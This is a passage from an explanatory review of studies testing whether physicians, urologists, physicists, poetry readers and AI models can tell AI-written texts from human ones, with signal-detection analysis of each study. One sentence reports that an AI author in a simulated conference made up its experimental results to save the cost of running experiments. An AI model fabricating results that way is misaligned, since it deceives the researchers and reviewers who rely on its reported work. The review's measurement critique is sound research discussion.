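Clinical trial researchers have argued for years about how to count such answers, because they also ask patients whether they think they received the real treatment or the sham. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual methods. One of them, an index by James and colleagues, runs from 0 to 1 and gives its best score of 1 both when everybody answers "don't know" and when everybody guesses wrong. Petroff and colleagues object that blinding is rarely meant to mislead people into the wrong answer.

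They also doubt that "don't know" measures ignorance. In a heart trial that two of them lead, patients at two hospitals answered the same question after the same procedure, and 29% said "don't know" at one hospital compared with 72% at the other. They argue that the difference came from how staff and patients talked to each other. Another index, by Bang and colleagues, gives more weight to definite guesses for a related reason. According to *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials*, "don't know" can be a cautious answer from someone who wants to appear balanced. A physician who grades for a study that depends on blinding, and who also helped write the study, has some reason to give that answer.

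Petroff and colleagues would remove the "don't know" option and make people guess. Where the data already contain such answers, they suggest splitting them evenly between the two choices. For these studies, their index is then the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0 for perfect blinding, +1 when every guess is right and −1 when every guess is wrong. The table below uses the *Science* figures and the CaBot count of 62 texts.

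| Judges | Right | Wrong | "Can't tell" | Right among guesses made | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five physicians, CaBot | 26% | 71% | 3% | 27% | −0.45 |
| Grader 1, emergency cases | 15.2% | 1.2% | 83.6% | 93% | +0.14 |
| Grader 2, emergency cases | 3.1% | 2.5% | 94.4% | 55% | +0.01 |

If the first column is read as accuracy, grader 1 seems to have done worse than CaBot's judges. The index instead shows that grader 1 had a small ability to recognise the source, grader 2 had none, and CaBot's judges were wrong much more often than right. Petroff and colleagues discuss a made-up case almost identical to grader 1's answers, with 15% right, none wrong and 85% "don't know". James's index gives this case 0.85, which suggests good blinding, but Petroff and colleagues say that the blinding "obviously did not work well."

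The graders scored each list from 0 to 5 by how close it came to the true diagnosis, and 4 or 5 counted as a success. This leaves less room for bias than a rating of overall quality, but it does leave some, since the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. If the lists that grader 1 recognised were spread evenly over the four sources and three stages, there would be 11 or 12 for each source at each stage. At triage, o1 led the better internist by 9 patients, so a biased grader could in principle have produced a gap of that size. But the bias would have had to be heavy and affect most of the recognised lists, and grader 2 would have had to go along with it, because the two settled their disagreements by discussion. It seems more likely that the leak had little or no effect.

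### Diagnoses scored against the truth

The study's main result is the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Internist 1 | Internist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led at every stage, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two. At admission, it led internist 1 by two patients.

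These scores show a difference in quality that the source guesses could not. Grader 2 answered "can't tell" for nearly all the lists, yet at triage o1's lists included the right disease 12 to 17 percentage points more often than the internists' lists. A list can look like a physician's work whether or not it includes the correct diagnosis. If the researchers had reported only the guesses, a reader might have concluded that o1 was about as good as the internists.

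The comparison is narrower than some of the coverage implied. *Science*'s press release said that the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write second-opinion lists, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, written by an emergency physician for You Can Know Things, pointed out that the two human competitors were internists, so the study never tested emergency doctors. The physician judged the model no better than the internists at admission, the stage they handle regularly. The physician added that a doctor seeing a new emergency patient mainly wants to know whether something could kill them, and so deliberately lists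 dangerous possibilities even when a harmless one is more likely. Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this and call the emergency experiment a proof of concept.

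## Urologists judging research abstracts

An abstract is the summary of a few hundred words at the start of a research paper. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many medical researchers have tested whether specialists can tell AI-written abstracts from published ones. The overall accuracy of the panels has ranged from about a third to 93%. The most informative of these studies, published in October 2026, used urologists (specialists in the urinary tract and male reproductive organs) as judges.

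### The first ChatGPT abstracts

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 recent papers from five leading journals, including *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, and asked it to write an abstract for each in the style of its journal. They used a version from two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Four members of the study team then read 25 abstracts each, a mix of real and generated. They correctly identified 34 of the 50 AI abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14%), for a d′ of about 1.5. The reviewers described the abstracts they suspected as vague and superficial.

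The set-up made ChatGPT's abstracts easier to spot in some ways. ChatGPT saw only the title and journal, so it had to invent every result, and only 8 of its 50 abstracts followed the journal's heading format. The reviewers also worked on the project, so they may have known more than most readers about how ChatGPT wrote.

### Four versions of each study

In *Confidence without consensus*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) removed several of these clues. They chose 15 urology papers published in 2025 or 2026, including clinical trials, systematic reviews and guidelines. They deleted titles, authors and journal names and gave the main text to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Using the same prompt, they asked each model for one abstract per paper, with 230 to 250 words under four headings and no figures that were not in the text. The researchers used ordinary paid chat subscriptions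 with web search off and kept the first output unedited.

The test used 60 abstracts, 15 written by humans and 45 by AI. Eight urologists read all of them, making 480 judgments. For each abstract they answered "human", "AI" or "unsure", said how confident they were, and rated its quality and credibility.

Because all four versions described the same study, no judge could succeed by noticing an odd topic or implausible data. The versions differed only in which findings they reported, what they emphasised and how they read. But each urologist saw every study four times and could compare versions from memory. All eight also read the abstracts in the same order, so the effect of an abstract can't be separated from the effect of its position.

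The researchers changed the headings of the human abstracts to match the four in the prompt, so that heading style couldn't be used to tell the two groups apart. Length was harder to control. The models exceeded the word limit in 35 of 45 abstracts, which probably made them harder to identify, since the published abstracts averaged 316 words and a set of AI texts all close to 240 would have stood out. The human abstracts still varied much more in length, from 135 to 572 words, compared with 241 to 377 for the AI ones. The three shortest abstracts and the longest were human, as were the three with almost no numbers. A urologist could have correctly identified these as human by their length or lack of numbers, without recognising anything about AI prose.

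Authors who published in 2025 and 2026, however, may have used AI to edit their own abstracts, in which case some of the urologists' "false alarms" were partly correct.

The senior author supplied about 30 recent articles, and the first author picked 15 of them by convenience rather than at random. Neither served as a judge, but a different 15 papers might have given different rates.

### Hits, false alarms and a slight ability

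Hack and colleagues left out the 14 "unsure" answers. The urologists were right in 172 of the remaining 349 judgments of AI abstracts, a hit rate of 49.3%. They were right in 73 of 117 judgments of human abstracts (62.4%), so their false-alarm rate was 37.6%. From these two rates,

$$d' = z(0.493) - z(0.376) \approx -0.02 + 0.32 = 0.30$$

and c is about +0.17, a mild leaning towards "human". Balanced accuracy is 56%. The share of all judgments that were correct is lower, at 53%, because three quarters of the abstracts came from AI and the urologists did worse on those. Somebody who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%.

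Treating the judgments as independent gives a 95% interval for d′ of about 0.03 to 0.56, so the urologists probably had some ability to tell the abstracts apart, but not much.

The 49.3% is only the hit rate, but Hack and colleagues call it "overall accuracy". They compare it with an accuracy of exactly 50% in an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke*, a figure that covers both human and AI essays.

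The study's main significance test measures how much the judges leaned towards answering "human", not how well they could tell the two kinds of abstract apart. It compares their accuracy on human abstracts (62.4%) with their accuracy on AI abstracts (49.3%) and finds a significant difference (p = .011). Judges who identified 90% of each kind correctly would have shown no difference on this test, while judges who ignored the text and answered "human" 60% of the time would have shown a large one.

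### Differences between the models

The urologists' results depended on which model wrote the abstract.

| Writer | Judged "AI" | d′ | Mean quality (1 to 5) | Mean credibility (1 to 5) | Numerical values per abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 37.6% | – | 3.52 | 3.39 | 29.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 | 3.48 | 3.42 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 | 3.50 | 3.35 | 34.5 |
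| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 | 3.21 | 3.28 | 65.8 |

The urologists labeled Claude's abstracts as AI about as often as the published ones, so they had almost no ability to tell them apart. Each model's d′ has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a small ability to spot Claude's abstracts could have gone undetected, and Gemini could belong with either Claude or GPT. The best-supported difference between models is the one between Claude and GPT, which was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .038).

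The significance tests against human abstracts have the same flaw as the main one. Hack and colleagues report that the urologists correctly identified Claude's abstracts significantly less often than human ones (40.0% against 62.4%, p = .003), and that GPT's abstracts did not differ significantly from human ones in detectability. Claude's abstracts blended in and GPT's stood out, but a reader could take these results to mean the reverse. The urologists called about 60% of the abstracts human in both the Claude group and the published group, which was correct for the published abstracts and wrong for Claude's.

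Hack and colleagues suggest that numbers made GPT's abstracts easier to identify. They contained about twice as many numbers as abstracts from any other source, which may have made them seem mechanical. That is plausible, but the urologists' comments don't obviously support it, since they said they suspected AI when a text was generic and lacked concrete clinical detail. The published measurements also don't explain why Claude did better than Gemini. Gemini's abstracts were slightly closer to the human ones in how many numbers they contained, though they were also the shortest on average.

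A similar study in ear, nose and throat medicine gives some support to the ranking. Twenty clinicians judged abstracts from four models in a nearly identical design and were right 44.7% of the time. Hack and colleagues report that Claude was again among the models that judges most often took for human, while xAI's Grok was by far the easiest to detect. They describe the two studies as independent. The specialties and judges did differ, but Hack led both studies, so they could share any quirk of the method. Unlike the urologists, the ear, nose and throat clinicians mistook human abstracts for AI more often than the reverse.

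### Confidence and agreement

The urologists trying to spot AI-written abstracts did not know when they were guessing. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 262 of 466 judgments, and they were right in 137 of those (52%), about the same rate as overall.

| Confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 9 | 62 | 133 | 203 | 59 |
| Correct | 66.7% | 58.1% | 49.6% | 49.8% | 61.0% |

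The 61% score at the top confidence level comes from 59 judgments and could easily be chance. Because AI wrote three quarters of the abstracts, answering "AI" more often when confident would also raise the score, even if the urologists were no better at telling AI abstracts from human ones.

Hack and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ ("kappa"), a statistic for three or more judges who sort the same items into categories:

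$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is how often two judges picked at random give an item the same label, and P_e is how often they would do so by luck, given how common each label is. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by luck. The urologists answered "AI" 45% of the time, "human" 52% and "unsure" 3%, so P_e is about 0.475. The reported κ of −0.009 implies that two urologists gave the same label about 47% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by luck.

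Judges with low accuracy can still agree with each other if they share a mistaken idea of AI prose, as some of Dr. CaBot's judges may have done. The urologists had no shared idea, right or wrong. Agreement also tends to rise with ability, because judges who can recognise the source will often give the same label. Eight judges as good as the reviewers in Gao's study would reach a κ of about 0.2 on this set from that ability alone. The rates in the urology study would produce a κ of only about 0.02, and the measured value is consistent with that.

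Judges agree more when there is something definite to find. For *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI tools and four surgeons in training to write a short review of robotic and keyhole liver surgery. Three experienced liver surgeons identified the AI texts 73% of the time and mistook a human text for AI in one of 12 judgments, which gives a d′ of about 2. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, listed every reference in the human texts but only 46% of those in the AI texts. The surgeons' published guesses give a κ of about 0.4. DeTemple and colleagues report an agreement of 0.79 on a similar scale, but that figure may refer to the surgeons' quality scores. The article came out in July 2026, but the texts date from before Google released its Bard chatbot in 2023. All three surgeons mistook the text by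 GPT-4, the most advanced OpenAI model in the set, for a human's.

The panel had only eight urologists, so one person could change the results. Hack and colleagues found that one reviewer gave 9 of the 14 "unsure" answers, and that without this person the differences between human abstracts and those by GPT and Gemini also became significant. The panel's only attending, a fully qualified senior doctor, was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the seven residents, who were still in specialist training.

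These figures show that the reviewer whose removal changed the results was the panel's one senior urologist. A score of 54.9% is 28 right out of 51, and a reviewer has 51 answers left to count only after answering "unsure" nine times out of 60. The senior urologist must have leaned less towards "human" than the residents did. One person is too few to show the effect of seniority, and the study's findings about "urologists" are mostly about trainees.

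### Quality and credibility

The urologists rated GPT's abstracts lower for quality than the human ones (3.21 against 3.52, p = .046), and Claude's and Gemini's about the same as the human ones. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly by source. Hack and colleagues conclude that quality had little to do with whether judges recognised the author, but the urologists identified GPT's abstracts as AI most often and also rated them lowest for quality.

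The order of the questions may account for some of this. The urologists guessed who wrote each abstract before rating it, so suspecting AI could have lowered their scores. *Artificial intelligence generated editorials in radiology* points to such an effect. Its raters scored editorials by GPT-4 slightly higher than editorials by people on most measures. But when they saw one of each side by side, they preferred to publish the one they believed to be human 82% of the time.

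Silva, Khera and colleagues found a similar pattern in the *Stroke* essay contest, reported in *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content*. They had 38 members of the journal's editorial board assess 22 human essays and 12 AI ones. The reviewers gave the AI essays higher marks for composition but were less likely to name an essay best in its topic if they thought AI had written it. They were also more likely to attribute an essay to AI when they found it persuasive, whereas the CaBot judge expected AI prose to be muddled. If ideas about AI writing differ this much between panels, whether a text passes as human can depend on which experts judge it.

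The equal credibility scores in the urology study are weak evidence that the abstracts were equally credible. Hack and colleagues measured the reliability of the eight urologists' average rating of an abstract, where 1 means fully reliable. It was 0.25 for quality and 0.06 for credibility. Ratings that barely separate one abstract from another could not have shown a modest difference between writers.

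Researchers sometimes infer from quality ratings alone that readers cannot tell texts apart. Holland, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Medical Research Abstracts Written by Surgical Trainees and Senior Surgeons*, asked five surgeons to grade and rank four versions of ten abstracts: a trainee's, a senior surgeon's and one each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The grades did not differ significantly, and GPT-4's version came first most often, in 16 of 50 rankings. The paper concludes that chatbot abstracts are "difficult to distinguish" from surgeons', but nobody asked the surgeons which were which. They might have been able to tell and still have graded all four about equally.

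### Why other panels scored higher or lower

A later study suggests that the invented results do not explain the high score in Gao's study. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, used the same prompt for 60 papers on spine surgery, so their two chatbots also worked from little more than a title. Eight spine specialists with more than ten years' experience caught 62 of 128 AI abstracts (48%) and wrongly flagged 49 of 112 human ones (44%), a d′ of about 0.1. (The paper's summary gives 55.9% as the share of AI abstracts they recognised, but that figure is the positive predictive value, the share of their "AI" answers that were right.) The members of Gao's team may have learned what to look for through their connection with the experiment, while the spine specialists had no such connection. ChatGPT had also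 changed between the two studies.

Human and AI abstracts should differ less when the model is given the results. Levin, Pareja and colleagues, in *Association of reviewer experience with discriminating human-written versus ChatGPT-written abstracts*, invented ten studies of gynaecological cancer, wrote the abstracts themselves and had ChatGPT write its own versions from the same titles and results. Thirty doctors were right in 300 of 600 judgments, and their hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 46.3%. The ten senior reviewers were right 60% of the time, and the juniors and residents 45%. Pan and Florian-Rodriguez (2024), in *Human vs machine*, gave ChatGPT selected results from real gynaecology papers, and their reviewers also had a d′ of almost exactly zero.

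The highest score came from judges who had read the papers. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023) used a tool based on GPT-3.5 to write abstracts for 30 laboratory-science papers. Eight senior researchers read each paper in full and then tried to identify the original abstract. They were right in 224 of 240 judgments (93%). The 240 judgments covered 480 texts, so the judges were evidently choosing between two abstracts, which is easier than judging one at a time. Even so, their score corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1.

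The model was also weak at this task. In abstracts with three headings, it spent about half as many words on results as the human authors did. The researchers rated its abstracts 4.7 out of 10 for quality on average and the human authors' abstracts 8.1. The judges were right every time when an abstract had no headings but 84% of the time when it had four, as all the urology abstracts did. Headings make a writer give methods and results their own space, which hides a tendency to skimp on them.

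Orthopaedic surgeons did worst. Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, showed 21 abstracts to three residents, three professors and one doctor from another field. The residents were right 35% of the time and the professors 32%. Five of these six scored below 50%, which suggests that they, like CaBot's judges, noticed real differences but drew the wrong conclusions from them. The professors took a sensible general context and a useful conclusion as signs of a human author, but ChatGPT could evidently produce both.

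The doctor from outside orthopaedics got 16 of 21 right (76%). Someone guessing would do at least that well about once in 75 attempts. This reviewer had a special interest in statistics and looked at how the abstracts presented their numbers, treating mistakes as a sign of a human author and flawless presentation as a sign of AI. One person's result on 21 abstracts is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the right clue matters more than knowledge of the subject.

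| Judges | What the AI received | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study team members, general medicine | Title and journal | 68% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Spine specialists | Title and journal | 48% | 44% | 0.1 |
| Orthopaedic surgeons | Topic | 26% | 58% | −0.9 |
| Gynaecological cancer doctors | Title and results | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| Gynaecologists | Title, format and selected results | 42% | 43% | 0 |
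| Urologists | Main text of the paper | 49% | 38% | 0.3 |
| Liver surgeons (short reviews) | Topic | 73% | 8% | 2.0 |

The models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but the rates did not fall accordingly. The urologists judged abstracts from the newest models and did slightly better than the spine specialists and both groups of gynaecologists did with much older ones. The studies also differ in other ways, so the table cannot show whether AI abstracts have become harder to spot.

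The detection rates also don't track the accuracy of the abstracts. Kim and colleagues found that about a third of the chatbots' abstracts reached conclusions inconsistent with those of the real papers, whose data the chatbots could not access. The spine specialists still caught fewer than half of the AI abstracts they saw. Cheng's judges caught nearly all of theirs, though only 3 of the 30 AI abstracts had a wrong conclusion. Hack and colleagues did not score their abstracts for factual accuracy, so Claude's near-zero d′ does not indicate whether its summaries were right.

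## Physicists judging research proposals

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) asked four physicists, and then several AI models, to tell AI research proposals from human ones and to mark them. The physicists were right about three times in four, much better than the urologists, who could barely tell AI abstracts from published ones. The physicists still gave the AI and human proposals the same marks. The best AI model identified every proposal correctly, and all the models gave the AI proposals higher marks.

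### Thirty-two proposals on one template

The team, led from the University of Tokyo, took eight projects from graduate students and postdocs working on them. The subjects ranged from the rapid expansion of the early universe to the debris from cutting ceramics with lasers. Each researcher wrote a title, a short background and a goal, and then a one-page proposal. A student from outside the project's field gave the same title, background and goal to three AI models, ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, using a fixed prompt, and kept the first output. The models wrote their proposals between June and September 2025. That made 32 proposals, 8 human and 24 AI.

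All the proposals followed one template: the title, one sentence of background, one sentence on the goal, and a method of at most five steps, each with a time, in under 300 words. The human writers and the models knew the marking criteria in advance. The prompt did not ask the models to sound human, so their proposals were much like what a researcher in a hurry would have got from a chatbot in 2025.

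The judges were faculty members or senior postdocs. They did not specialise in every topic, which is also true of most grant panels. They read all 32 proposals without names and in a uniform layout. They first labelled each one "human" or "AI", then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources, and feasibility. Nobody told them how many came from AI.

### Right about three times in four

The physicists correctly identified AI proposals in 76 of 96 judgments (79%) and human ones in 23 of 32 (72%). The false-alarm rate is therefore 28%, d′ is about 1.4 and c is about −0.1, so they could clearly tell the two apart and had little bias towards either answer. Few panels do this well with text. Of the 24 results on text in the review by Ramos, only two were clearly above 50%, although two raters in one small study identified AI-written personal statements for a physiotherapy course with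 97% and 99% accuracy.

The physicists' individual scores ranged from 59% to 88%, which fits 19 and 28 correct answers out of 32. The other two must then have averaged 26 (81%), so one judge did much worse than the rest. That judge would have scored 75% by answering "AI" every time. Liu and colleagues do not give each judge's hit and false-alarm rates, so the low score could come from difficulty telling AI and human proposals apart or from a strong tendency to answer "human".

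The physicists were also more reliable when they answered "AI" (76 of 85 correct) than when they answered "human" (23 of 43 correct). Three quarters of the proposals came from AI, so they mistook 20 AI proposals for human work, almost as many as the 23 human proposals they recognised.

The physicists spotted ChatGPT's proposals most often (84%), followed by DeepSeek's (81%) and Claude's (72%). With 32 judgments for each model, these differences could easily be due to chance.

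### Clues that pointed both ways

The judges also wrote down their reasons. They suspected AI when a proposal looked "too clean", had a very tight five-step structure, cited nothing, gave round-number or unrealistic timelines, or listed irrelevant tools and fashionable machine-learning terms. They thought a proposal was human-written when it cited papers by author and year, said "we", kept to a modest scope, or used insider jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs".

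Liu and colleagues report that the judges often disagreed about what a clue meant, with one reading a feature of a proposal as a sign of a human author and another reading the same feature as a sign of AI. One judge's reason for answering "AI" was having "already selected two humans", which has nothing to do with the text.

Some of the clues were also unreliable. The template capped the method at five steps, so a tidy five-step plan showed mainly that the writer had followed instructions. Liu and colleagues print all four proposals for one project, on whether a certain kind of field could have driven the early expansion of the universe, and all four have five steps. The judges treated a lack of citations as a sign of AI, but the human proposal cites no papers. They treated references to LiteBIRD, a planned Japanese-led satellite, as a sign of a human insider, but ChatGPT's proposal mentions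 it. They were also suspicious of a tacked-on step using a large language model, but the researcher behind the laser project had suggested using such models in the goal given to every writer.

The timelines were a better clue, at least in this example. The human author planned 12 to 16 weeks of work and called the project an "internship". DeepSeek's proposal ran 12 months, Claude's 15 and ChatGPT's 20, and all three included publishing the results. A physicist who knows how long such a calculation takes a student could have identified the human proposal from the schedule alone.

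### Corrected texts, colleagues as judges and eight human proposals

Before the test, the researchers asked ChatGPT to correct typing and grammar mistakes in every human proposal and change as little as possible. This stopped judges from identifying human work by its misspellings, but it may also have left some of ChatGPT's phrasing in the texts. If so, some of the nine times physicists mistook human work for AI work may have been reactions to words an AI had chosen.

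The four judges also co-wrote the paper. The human proposals probably came from people, or at least institutes, they knew, since one of their reasons for answering "human" was that a reference pointed to an author at a particular institute. Judges who recognise a colleague's project can score well without noticing anything about AI writing. The correction by ChatGPT probably lowered the physicists' score and this familiarity probably raised it, but the study's design gives no way to measure either effect.

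There were only eight human proposals, and each received four of the 32 judgments, so a single one that every judge took for AI work would account for nearly half of the false alarms. Treating all the judgments as independent gives a 95% interval for d′ of about 0.8 to 1.9, which understates the uncertainty. The physicists could almost certainly tell the two kinds of proposal apart to some degree, but proposals from eight other researchers might have produced quite a different false-alarm rate.

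### Equal marks from judges who could tell

The physicists gave the AI proposals an average of 3.51 out of 5 and the human ones 3.52. DeepSeek's proposals averaged highest at 3.74, Claude's tied with the human ones at 3.52, and ChatGPT's averaged lowest at 3.25. So the judges noticed a difference between AI and human proposals but did not think it made the AI ones worse.

Some signs of AI authorship have little to do with a proposal's quality. For example, a schedule in round months may reveal that a chatbot wrote the plan without making it much worse.

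The tie between the two averages is imprecise, because scores varied so much between projects that the study could have missed a true difference of about half a point in either direction. The physicists preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects. One weak human proposal, on where pairs of black holes merge, scored only 2.4, and without it the human average would have been about 3.7. Like the urologists, the judges guessed the source before they scored, which may have affected the scores. Liu and colleagues do not report how scores differed between proposals that a judge called AI and those the judge called human.

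They do report that the AI proposals' advantage shrank as the human proposal got better, with a correlation of −0.95. Much of this follows from defining the advantage as the AI score minus the human score, which falls as the human score rises unless the AI score rises just as fast. The correlation could simply mean that the AI proposals were of fairly steady quality while the human ones varied more.

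The marks also cover only what fits on one page. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, asked GPT-4o and two other AI tools from mid-2025 to find the relevant literature for the same eight projects. Less than 6% of the references appeared in both the experts' lists and the AI lists. This was a strict measure, because a paper counted as shared only if the expert and the model also put it in the same category. Of the AI references, 64% had at least one wrong detail, such as the author, year or link, and 3% pointed to papers that do not exist. Judges can't see these weaknesses in a 300-word plan with no reference list. Newer models have fewer of them, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 made no such errors in a check on one project.

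### AI models as judges

In mid-2026 Liu and colleagues gave the same 32 proposals and instructions to newer models.

| Judge | AI proposals recognised | Human proposals recognised | Mean score, AI proposals | Mean score, human proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 79% | 72% | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.41 | 3.47 |
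| Codex 5.5 Pro (scored first, then guessed) | 100% | 100% | 4.51 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 4.24 | 3.72 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 correctly identified the source of every proposal. Luck cannot explain this, because even a guesser who knew that each project had exactly one human proposal would get all eight right only once in about 65,000 attempts. However, the models saw all 32 proposals at once, so they could compare the four versions of each project and look for the odd one out. With only eight human proposals in the test, the true rate at which the models mistake human work for AI work could still be as high as about 30%. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the perfect score as proof of reliable detection in general.

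The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught fewer AI proposals than the physicists did, so Liu and colleagues describe it as worse. But it never mistook a human proposal for an AI one, and its balanced accuracy was 83%, compared with 76% for the physicists.

The two strongest models gave reasons much like the physicists'. They named uniform phases, round timelines and long lists of tools as signs of AI work, and specific citations and concrete parameter values as signs of human work. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. If they were, the physicists were looking at the right features but applying them unevenly.

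### Why the models preferred AI proposals

The three most capable AI judges scored the AI proposals 0.9 to 1.0 points above the human ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them about half a point above. Having the judges score the proposals before guessing their source made no difference. The models did not favour their own company's work, since Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 both ranked ChatGPT's proposals first, while the physicists had ranked them last.

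Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, which assumes that the physicists' marks were right. Nobody knows which of these plans would have worked best, so the models' marks could in principle reflect merits that the physicists overlooked. The marking scheme may also have helped the AI proposals, because it gave top marks for resources to plans that named their data, software and computing needs precisely. A model that applies this literally will reward a long list of tools even if a physicist finds half of them irrelevant. The gap was widest on resources and clarity, at 1.1 to 1.2 points, compared with about 0.6 to 0.75 on methods and feasibility.

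In the physics study, the models gave the human proposals almost the same marks as the physicists did but marked the AI proposals higher than the physicists did, so general leniency does not explain the gap. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), by contrast, reports that fully AI-written peer reviews give higher scores than human reviews do to papers of every quality.

Experiments that change the wording but keep the content give better evidence that style affects reviewers' judgments. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a machine-learning conference with AI reviewers. When a model reworded 40% of a human paper without changing its content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that wording alone can change an AI reviewer's verdict.

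In the same simulation, three AI reviewers scored AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points above human papers on the same topics, although the AI author had made up its experimental results to save the cost of running the experiments. Li and colleagues then showed the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in the AI paper's favour to people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who wrote what. These readers preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (57%) and the AI paper in 10 (33%), with three ties. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the AI reviewers' preference.

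### Recognising an author from one text

The AI judges in the physics study had a whole batch to compare, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document with no tools or reference texts. They asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose, and which had supplied the ideas. The collection of about 36,000 documents included several hundred research proposals and reviews of them. The three strongest models tested on the whole collection correctly identified who wrote the prose 94% to 95% of the time, averaged over the different mixtures of human and AI work. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, recognised 97% of the fully AI texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as AI.

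The two models with perfect scores on the physics proposals did less well here, on a sample of 860 documents. Claude Opus 4.8 was right about the prose 81% of the time and GPT-5.5 88%. One reason is that the sample included many human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, which Desai and colleagues count as AI prose however light the editing. By that rule, all eight human proposals in the physics study were AI prose, because ChatGPT had corrected them, so Claude Opus 4.8's eight answers of "human" would be wrong about the prose but right about the ideas. Detection has improved quickly. GPT-4o, which wrote a quarter of the physics proposals, was right about the prose only 55% of the time.

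Models can also detect much finer differences than the one between AI and human writing. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified which company's model had written a text for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. It succeeded mostly with reviewers whose writing was probably in its training data, and it identified none of those whose names it rated as unfamiliar.

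Judges can fail to tell AI work from human work even when the two differ, as with the short-story answers that a simple statistical model sorted better than people did. The weakest physicist was 59% accurate, and a study with only that judge might have led readers to conclude that AI proposals were nearly indistinguishable from human ones. On the same 32 pages, the best physicist scored 88% and two models scored 100%. A detectable difference can also be unimportant. For example, the habits that gave away the companies' models included missing commas in lists and spaces around dashes.

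## General readers, poets and trained writers judging poems and fiction

The four physicists could usually tell AI proposals from human ones but gave both the same marks. By contrast, readers in the most widely reported study of AI poetry did slightly worse than guessing at telling AI poems from human ones, and they preferred the AI poems. They were ordinary readers, not poets or critics, and later studies with more expert judges mostly had different results.

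### Poems in the style of ten poets

*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, *Scientific Reports*, 2024) used five fairly short, lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, regardless of quality. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and judged which were which.

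The readers were right 46.6% of the time, according to the review of earlier experiments in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025). Over about 16,000 judgments, that is too far below 50% to be chance, but the gap is small. For readers with no bias toward either answer, it corresponds to a d′ of about −0.17, compared with −0.9 for the physicians who judged Dr. CaBot.

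Most of these readers knew little about poetry. Porter and Machery reported that 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less and that 66.8% were not at all familiar with the poet they were judging, figures that Davis (2024) quotes in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Porter and Machery found that people with more experience did no better, but only about 160 of the readers read poetry more than a few times a year, and even people who read it every month aren't necessarily specialists.

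Porter and Machery's explanation is that readers assumed easy poems were by humans and difficult ones by AI. ChatGPT's poems stated a mood or theme plainly, while the human poems often needed a second reading. Participants wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. The human poem that participants most often mistook for AI work was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". According to Smithsonian magazine, one reader complained that it made no sense and wasn't written by someone with feelings.

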